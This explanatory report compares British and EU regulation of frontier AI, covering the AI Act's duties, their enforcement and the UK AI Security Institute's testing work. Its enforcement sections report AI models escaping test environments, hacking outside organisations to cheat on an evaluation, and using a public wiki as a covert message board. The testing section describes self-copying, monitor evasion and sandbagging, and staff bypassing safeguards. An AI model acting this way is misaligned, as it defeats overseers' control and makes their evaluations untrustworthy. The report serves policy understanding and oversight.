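# The United Kingdom's divergence from the European Union on frontier AI regulation

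## How Britain and the EU came to regulate AI separately

The United Kingdom and the European Union regulate frontier AI differently. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the systems built on them. The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) puts binding duties on the companies that make these models. Britain has no equivalent law. Its ministers rely on laws passed for other purposes, voluntary agreements with developers, and a government body that tests models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The split is recent. EU law applied in Britain until the end of 2020, and in early 2023 neither side had a law aimed at frontier models.

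### Why governments single out the makers

For the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British government counted a model as frontier if it was highly versatile and at least as capable as the best models then available. Under this definition, an unchanged model can stop qualifying when a rival releases a better one. That is good enough for a summit, but a company needs to know in advance whether a law covers it. EU legislators dealt with this problem in the AI Act by presuming that a model poses "systemic risk" once the computation used to train it passes a set amount.

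Most law that touches AI falls on the firm using it. A bank that scores loan applications with a model answers to the financial regulator for the results, whoever built the model. The UK government's February 2024 policy paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gives the fullest official explanation of why this arrangement works less well for frontier models. One general-purpose model can be used in products across many sectors, so a single flaw can cause harm in all of them at once. The paper's example is a biased model used in both healthcare and recruitment software. No single regulator's remit covers such a model. The firms that deploy it may be badly placed to find its faults, and even its developers do not always know what it can do until they test it.

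The same paper describes a hypothetical case in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The company built the tool on a foundation model (a large model that others adapt to their own uses), which a foreign developer had trained on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, and she brings a discrimination claim. Equality law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although the firm had the least chance of spotting the fault, and will hold the software company liable only in limited circumstances. The fault began with the foreign developer, which is the hardest to hold liable.

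The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by a cross-party group of MPs, says that most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Rules that bind only the users of AI therefore apply to British firms but not to these developers. Rules for developers would have to be effective against foreign companies that can choose where they sell.

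### One law, or many regulators

The EU regulates AI through a single statute covering every sector, the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, requires disclosure in some other cases, such as telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine, and leaves most of the rest alone. The Act takes this form largely because the EU legislates on products chiefly to keep one market among 27 countries, and different rules for software in Germany and Spain would defeat that purpose. An EU regulation also applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments passing their own versions.

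Britain's method dates from 29 March 2023, when ministers published a white paper, a formal statement of policy that often precedes a law. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) shares its title with the paper of the following year, which was the official response to the consultation on it. It set out five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
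- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Ministers asked existing regulators, including the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, the Financial Conduct Authority for finance and Ofcom for communications, to interpret these principles within their own fields. There would be no new AI regulator, and the principles would have no legal force at first. The government expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to them later, if experience showed a need. A central government team would watch for risks and for gaps between regulators' remits.

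The EU's AI Act classes AI recruitment tools as high-risk. Once its high-risk provisions apply, the maker of such a tool must meet the Act's requirements before selling it anywhere in the Union. Britain does not require the tool to be approved or registered as AI, but the Information Commissioner can act against misuse of applicants' data, and a rejected candidate can sue for discrimination.

Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, argued in the white paper's foreword that legislating too early would put undue burdens on business. She also argued that the risk lies in how AI is used, so a chatbot summarising an article is a different matter from the same chatbot giving medical advice. This is a reasonable position for the recruitment tool. The UK government itself described the weakness. Companies had complained that a "complex patchwork" of legal requirements left them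 uncertain, and the government's remedy was a set of principles without statutory backing. Those principles could not give a regulator power over a model's developer if it had none already.

The law firm Freshfields read the white paper as dismissing any wide-ranging EU-style law, and noted that the consultation drew 409 written responses. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Britain still relied on separate laws and regulators for data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. By then, however, a government spokesperson was warning against assuming that this framework "will always be sufficient".

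### What leaving the EU changed

Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, but EU law continued to apply there until a transition period ended on 31 December 2020. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act less than four months later, on 21 April 2021. The Act therefore never became British law, and Britain had no ministers in the Council or members of the European Parliament to vote on it.

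The Conservative government of the time presented this as an advantage. Donelan wrote that "having exited the European Union we are free to establish a regulatory approach" that would make the country an AI superpower. *The UK's approach to AI*, an article on the legal news site JD Supra, remarked that the government often framed its technology policies as a use of "Brexit freedoms". The law firm Steptoe wrote in *UK articulates pro-innovation approach to AI* that differing from the EU on matters like this was part of what advocates of Brexit had wanted.

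Brexit allowed Britain to diverge from EU rules but did not require it to, and on data protection Britain stayed close to EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, took effect in 2018 while Britain was still a member, and Britain kept a near copy, the "UK GDPR", when it left. Developers who train models on personal data therefore need a lawful basis for doing so in both Britain and the EU, and individuals have broadly the same rights to see and correct the data a company holds on them. In 2021 the Commission recognised British protection as adequate, which lets personal data flow from the EU without extra safeguards, and it renewed that recognition in 2025. Parliament loosened some of the rules, including those on automated decisions, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but a large departure from EU law would put the recognition at risk.

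Britain copied one major EU digital law but declined to write a counterpart to the next. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) lists the current British obligations of a firm that only uses AI as data protection, equality, consumer protection and sector-specific law, much of which resembles the law across the EU. A British company that sells AI to EU customers must also follow the AI Act. The two systems differ most for developers of frontier models.

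### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for such developers either. It regulated uses, for much the same reasons Donelan later gave, and a model with no particular use had no obvious place in it. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the omission hard to defend. That December, national governments added a first, rather vague provision on general-purpose AI to their version of the text. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the makers of foundation models.

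The EU's plan to regulate general-purpose models in its AI Act nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy argued that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha were young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. On 8 December 2023 negotiators reached a compromise that set some duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with systemic risk. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

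Both sides started with the idea of regulating how AI is used, and within the same year both found that this approach did not suit frontier models. The EU had a bill halfway through its legislature and could amend it. British ministers had ruled out a bill in March, and they turned to testing.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set out the British alternative at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the companies were testing their models for safety, and that the state should not leave them "marking their own homework". But Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because, he argued, nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government would instead build its own ability to evaluate models. It had put £100 million into a taskforce, and the companies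 had granted it privileged access to their models. Sunak now announced a permanent AI Safety Institute, the body that became AISI.

The same day, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's claim of ignorance "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), since researchers had spent years explaining how AI works and mapping its social and ethical risks. His objection was strong on discrimination and opaque decisions, where there was plenty of evidence. It was weaker on the dangers Sunak had in mind, such as help with biological weapons, because the developers themselves were unsure what the next model would be able to do.

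The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Kenya and six EU member states. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models through misuse or loss of control. It names cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. The signatories gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own risk-based policies,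 support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They accepted that their "approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and the declaration has no enforcement mechanism. Britain and the EU could therefore both sign it in good faith while the EU prepared a statute and Britain declined to.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI. China is not on the list. Governments and companies agreed that both had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after release, and leading developers pledged to give the new British institute priority access to their models.

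### The condition for binding rules

By February 2024 the institute had begun testing, and Britain was ahead of the EU in practical knowledge of frontier models. Seven developers had also published their safety policies before the summit, at the British government's request. But Britain was behind the EU in legislation. Steptoe's lawyers judged it one of the least regulatory major economies for AI, arguably even less regulatory than the United States, where President Biden had ordered the makers of the most powerful systems to report to the government.

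Sunak's ministers did not reject binding rules for ever. In the February paper the UK government expected every country to need legislation "once understanding of risk has matured", and sketched what it might contain: thresholds based on computing power and tested capabilities, with obligations on transparency, risk management and corporate governance for the few companies above them. This was not far from what EU negotiators had just agreed. But the government would consider legislating only if

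- it found existing safeguards no longer adequate
- it had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
- it was "not sufficiently confident that voluntary measures would be implemented effectively by all relevant parties"
- it judged that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- it was confident that binding rules would significantly reduce risk "without unduly dampening innovation and competition"

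All the conditions had to be met, and ministers set no measure for any of them. The condition on voluntary measures was especially hard to meet, because evidence that companies were falling short would have to come largely from the companies themselves. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in 2026 that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release or disclosure of incidents.

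Labour won the July 2024 election with a promise to legislate but has yet to introduce a bill. Sunak had justified waiting by citing a lack of understanding, whereas Labour's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued in December 2026 that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed its own law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'*).

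### Turning points, 2023 to 2026

- **29 March 2023:** Britain publishes its white paper, with five principles and no new law.
- **14 June 2023:** The European Parliament votes to put duties on the makers of foundation models.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Twenty-eight countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- **8 December 2023:** EU negotiators agree the AI Act, including rules for general-purpose models.
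- **6 February 2024:** The Sunak government states its conditions for binding rules.
- **17 July 2024:** The new Labour government promises a law on the most powerful models in the King's Speech, which lists its planned bills.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act comes into force.
- **11 February 2025:** Britain and the United States decline to sign the Paris declaration at the AI Action Summit.
- **14 February 2025:** The AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
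- **10 July 2025:** The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2025:** Those duties begin to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's powers to enforce them begin.
- **October 2026:** The British government adds an AI clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a bill on the security of essential services.
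- **9 November 2026:** Governments and companies launch the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a different text from the 2025 declaration.
- **18 November 2026:** The business committee's MPs identify ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.
- **30 November 2026:** Prime Minister Andy Burnham tells MPs that international agreement should come before a British AI law.
- **6 December 2026:** Reynolds rejects calls for a law on frontier AI.

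## What the EU requires of frontier AI developers

The AI Act places the models that the British government calls frontier in its category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act has no separate category for frontier AI, and the systemic-risk category also includes dozens of older models that newer ones have overtaken.

### Which models and companies the Act covers

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition applies however the company releases the model, whether as a free download, a paid service or in some other way. The model is the trained network itself. ChatGPT is an AI system built on such models, and other parts of the Act cover systems.

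"Significant generality" is hard to measure. Under guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program would not meet the second condition, regardless of how much computation its training used.

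The Act binds any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the required documents and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Google builds its Gemini models partly in London, but it has obligations to the EU for those models that it does not have to the British government.

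The Act does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, traces this exclusion to the definition in Article 3(63) and the limits on scope in Article 2(8). The exclusion attracted little public attention until the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations.

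### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. This is only a proxy for capability, but a company can estimate the amount of computation before training starts.

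Developers must check their own models against the threshold. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so a company planning a large training run may have to report a model before it exists. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary from Technology's Legal Edge, it must show from the model's capabilities that there is no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. If the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands.

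Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. The model has 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to run the model and four more to work out the corrections. The estimate is therefore:

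6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A second method estimates the number of operations from the hardware. Meta reported using about 30.8 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours, and each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, but chips in a large training run usually reach between a third and a half of their top speed. Assuming 35%, the total is 3.9 × 10²⁵. Both methods put the model at nearly four times the threshold.

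Meta must therefore notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties for this model. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the threshold, so only the basic duties apply.

The threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, scored close to the best American models of its day on many tests. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same calculation therefore gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

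In such cases the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the factors to consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives examples of the risks: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. The Commission accepted there that a model below the threshold could pose such risks through its reach or through "scaffolding", the extra software that gives a model tools and lets it act. A developer can ask for a new assessment six months after designation. The Commission can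 also change the threshold without a new law as technology advances.

### The duties

| Article | What the developer must do | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(a) | Keep technical documentation, and give it to the AI Office on request | All general-purpose |
| 53(1)(b) | Give companies that build on the model the information they need | All general-purpose |
| 53(1)(c) | Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All general-purpose |
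| 53(1)(d) | Publish a summary of the content used for training | All general-purpose |
| 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Systemic risk only |
| 55(1)(b) | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk only |
| 55(1)(c) | Record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" | Systemic risk only |
| 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and the hardware it sits on | Systemic risk only |

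EU copyright law lets companies copy published works to analyse them unless the owner has opted out. Developers must explain in their copyright policies how they find and respect those opt-outs, and the AI Act's preamble extends this to training done outside Europe. Britain has not settled how copyright should apply to AI training. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a law firm's regulatory update, reports that the government's position in May 2026 was that it "no longer has a preferred option" on AI and copyright.

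Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the two kinds of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Meta could not use this exemption for Llama 3.1 405B, even though anyone can download the model. A company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large. The Commission's guidelines suggest a cut-off of one third of the computation used to train the original model, which is far more than most firms use to customise one.

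Developers do not need a licence or other permission from the Commission to release a model in the EU. The Act also does not require them to give every new model to a government laboratory before release.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice adds detail that Article 55 leaves out about which tests developers should run and how much risk is too much. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from more than a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

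A company that signs the safety and security chapter first writes a framework setting out how it will judge risks and what level it will not accept. It then examines each model for at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company tests the model, compares the results with its own limits, and adds safeguards if the risk is too high. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. It must usually also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. It also commits to protecting the model from theft by outsiders or staff. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for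 a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

These commitments are firmer than anything the companies promised at Bletchley Park. But each company sets its own limits, so two signatories can test equally dangerous models and reach different conclusions about whether to release them.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can point to it as evidence that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among those that signed in the summer of 2025. No Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security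 chapter and called the copyright rules an over-reach, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and documentation.

Meta refused to sign the Code but was still bound by Articles 53 and 55. The Commission warned that it would probably send companies that had not signed more requests for information and model access, since it would know less about them.

### When the rules began to apply

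The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers of models already on the market by then, such as Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce the duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach in that year as "very cooperative".

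The powers began on 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets them out by article. The Commission can

- demand documents and information (Article 91)
- evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92)
- order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93)
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101)

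A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and one with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading or incomplete answers to its information requests, or for refusing access to a model. Cornelißen explains that an order under Article 93 normally follows a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Britain has no equivalent powers over developers.

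### What the AI Office has done

The first serious incident happened in July 2026, before the EU's enforcement powers took effect. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the aim was to cheat on the evaluation OpenAI was running. The 36-person team is the AI Office unit that would evaluate models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

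The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. The Office also opened a complaints tool, a channel for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on the models. It appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many of them had published only a sketchy summary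 of their training data, or none. Virkkunen did not name the companies questioned about safety, and said the Commission had not questioned some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, according to Cornelißen's timeline. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web had reported that OpenAI's leadership knew of the episode weeks before the company confirmed it in public. If the episode counts as a serious incident, waiting weeks to report it would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to do so "without undue delay".

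By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The next day Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He also said it was high time for the developers to "get their house in order".

In October the Commission turned specifically to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, states that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient. By late November the Commission was asking them how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also wanted information on reports that new frontier models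 are becoming harder to monitor.

At the start of December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, with a decision possible that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had not fined either company or opened a formal case against them.

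### Whether the Act covers a laboratory accident

The two companies have a possible defence because both incidents happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model from the Act before the model goes on the market. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers had quickly questioned whether the AI Office could act at all. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a product outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an agent escaping from a closed test.

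The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another route, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines lend this some support, because they say a model's life begins with its main training run, and the duty to assess systemic risks applies throughout that life. But the guidelines cannot override the Act, and a court may read Article 2(8) more strictly than the Commission does.

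The answer may depend on which model was involved. Stan described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, Sol. If a model was already on sale in the EU at the time, tests on it are hard to describe as research "prior to" its release. The company would have a much better argument if the model had never been released, which would give it a reason to keep its most dangerous experiments on unreleased models.

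### What the Digital Omnibus changed

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the rules on models, the EU postponed others, including those on high-risk uses. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act. Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, and the amendments were in force by the end of July, just before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

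The amendments cut back the rules for high-risk systems the most. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety law already covers. Osborne Clarke lists further changes, including exempting machinery from direct application of the Act. The amendments also tightened the law in places, adding a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

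The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. Cornelißen notes that this part of the Act, unlike the high-risk rules, already applies, and Osborne Clarke's list of the main amendments includes none that relaxes it. Frontier developers gained only minor relief, as sellers of finished products. For instance, they have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on sale.

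The result brings Britain and the EU closer together on ordinary AI, at least until the end of 2027. The maker of a recruitment tool does not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements in Germany, and Britain has no such requirements. They have moved further apart on frontier models, because the EU's rules became enforceable that same summer while Britain still had no bill.

### Too heavy or too weak

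Companies argued against the Act mainly in 2025. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked the Commission for a two-year pause covering both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding back European firms. The EU later gave them much of what they wanted on high-risk uses but nothing comparable on models. Kaplan argued that the Code would stunt the development of frontier models in Europe and harm the companies building on them. Whether EU rules delay the release of models is also disputed in Britain.

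Comparison with American law gives these critics some support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of frontier rules, including five American state bills that were passed or pending and one that California's governor had vetoed. It found that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider range of harms than any current state law. American bills generally set a higher computation threshold, and they count a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which are much harder to test for than a model's ability to help with a weapon.

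CSIS also found that all nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and mitigate risks. One of the nine was a proposal by Anthropic. A developer that already does these things for California has done much of what the EU requires, and the heaviest EU duties fall on companies that can afford training runs costing tens of millions of dollars or more. The complaint that the EU rules are too broad is therefore stronger than the complaint that they cost too much. A threshold that covers Llama 3.1 405B two years after its release takes up the AI Office's time as well as Meta's, and raising it would easily fix this.

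The opposite criticism grew in 2026. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with the support of two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk summarises the letter in a newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules. The signatories wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

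Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Defenders of the law usually point out that the Commission can check on developers if it chooses to. Article 92 gives it access to the models, developers face fines for false answers, and ENISA was testing two of the most capable models within six weeks of the powers taking effect. The Commission also has reason to build its first case carefully, since the decision will probably end up in court. These points answer the charge that the law is toothless, but not the concern about the Commission's capacity to enforce it. In July, the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people to cover every developer selling in a market of 27 countries, and much of what it knew about the summer's incidents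 came from the two companies whose conduct was in question.

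## The AI Security Institute and its change of name

The AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to the EU's AI Office, is a research laboratory with no legal powers over any company. It examines many of the models that the EU regulates, and it began more than a year before the EU's duties on their developers applied. It has over 100 technical staff, roughly three times as many people as the AI Office's evaluation unit.

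### A laboratory inside government

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, Donelan told a House of Lords committee that the government's taskforce on frontier AI was becoming the institute that Sunak had announced a week earlier (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, 2023). The same day, ministers argued in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that a public body was needed because developers were testing to no common standard and some tests required sensitive national security knowledge that only governments hold.

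The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would test models, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its founding paper said it would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers at the time of an early progress report, and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. By mid-2026, renamed the AI Security Institute, it had more than 100, a budget of £66 million a year, over £15 million for grants to outside researchers, and priority use of public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and other senior staff have run teams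 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An institute that tests frontier models has few other places to recruit from, but this means some of its leaders are judging the work of former employers.

The institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished the department. According to the UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the civil service. Two industry groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, had opposed the break-up in an open letter quoted in pharmaphorum's *New UK PM shuts down science and tech department*. They argued that splitting up work such as the institute's risked slowing momentum and investment.

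The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister but did not change its legal position. It is still a unit of a government department and has no Act of Parliament establishing it, so a later prime minister could move it again or close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

### How the institute gets hold of a model

Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. The commitment dates from the session on testing at Bletchley Park. The companies taking part included Amazon Web Services, Inflection AI and xAI, according to the chair's statement published by the UK government. Labour's plan to require developers to submit their models for testing has not yet become law.

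The institute also makes arrangements with individual companies. For example, it has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on research. Such memorandums are not normally legally binding. Developers give the institute varying levels of access. At a minimum, its staff can query the model before its release. In some cases, they can also train it further with the developer's own tools or learn how the company built it.

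The institute cannot test every model. It selects models by estimating how likely they are to have harmful capabilities, based on the computation used to train them and how widely available they will be (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It has no fixed threshold like the AI Act's, and it cannot require a developer to agree to testing.

The institute needs nobody's permission to test open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. This matters most for Chinese developers, none of which took part in the Bletchley session on testing. The institute has compared the cyber skills of two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed American models. The Chinese models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. Such tests usually come after release,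 when the developer can no longer recall the model.

### What the tests look for

The institute has limited time to test a new model before the company releases it, so it starts with quick, broad checks and moves on to slower, narrower ones. Staff first run automated sets of questions and tasks, which show roughly how the model compares with earlier ones. Where the results look worrying, subject specialists work with the model to try to bring out its full abilities. The institute also compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet, because a dangerous answer matters less if a search engine would have given it too. It has separate tests for agents, which use software tools and pursue a goal over many steps.

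A model can do badly on a test simply because the tester gave it poor instructions. One team therefore tries to draw out a model's best performance with better prompts, extra tools and sometimes further training. Without this work, the institute would probably understate how dangerous a model is.

The tests cover four main subjects.

- **Chemical and biological misuse.** The institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body, and publishes almost nothing about its methods. One early published result was that the accuracy of leading models on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. That measures knowledge, which is a long way from being able to make anything.
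- **Cyber attack.** By spring 2025 the institute had more than 80 automated tests, the hardest of which needed roughly the skill of a professional. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models complete half of apprentice-level tasks on average, compared with just over a tenth in early 2024.
- **Safeguards.** Staff try to get past the protections that make a model refuse harmful requests. They have done this for Anthropic, on early versions of a filter meant to block such requests. In its first round of tests, in 2023, the institute found that simple methods defeated the protections of models already on sale.
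- **Loss of control.** Staff test whether a model could copy itself, hide what it is doing or escape monitoring. They break each ability into smaller steps and test those on simulated websites and networks. One set has 50 tasks on self-copying alone.

Work on loss of control has revealed a problem for all the other tests. A model may notice that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* described early signs of the necessary abilities in recent models and listed methods the institute was trying for detecting them, such as reading the model's written reasoning or its internal activity. No conclusive method exists yet.

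### Who sees the results

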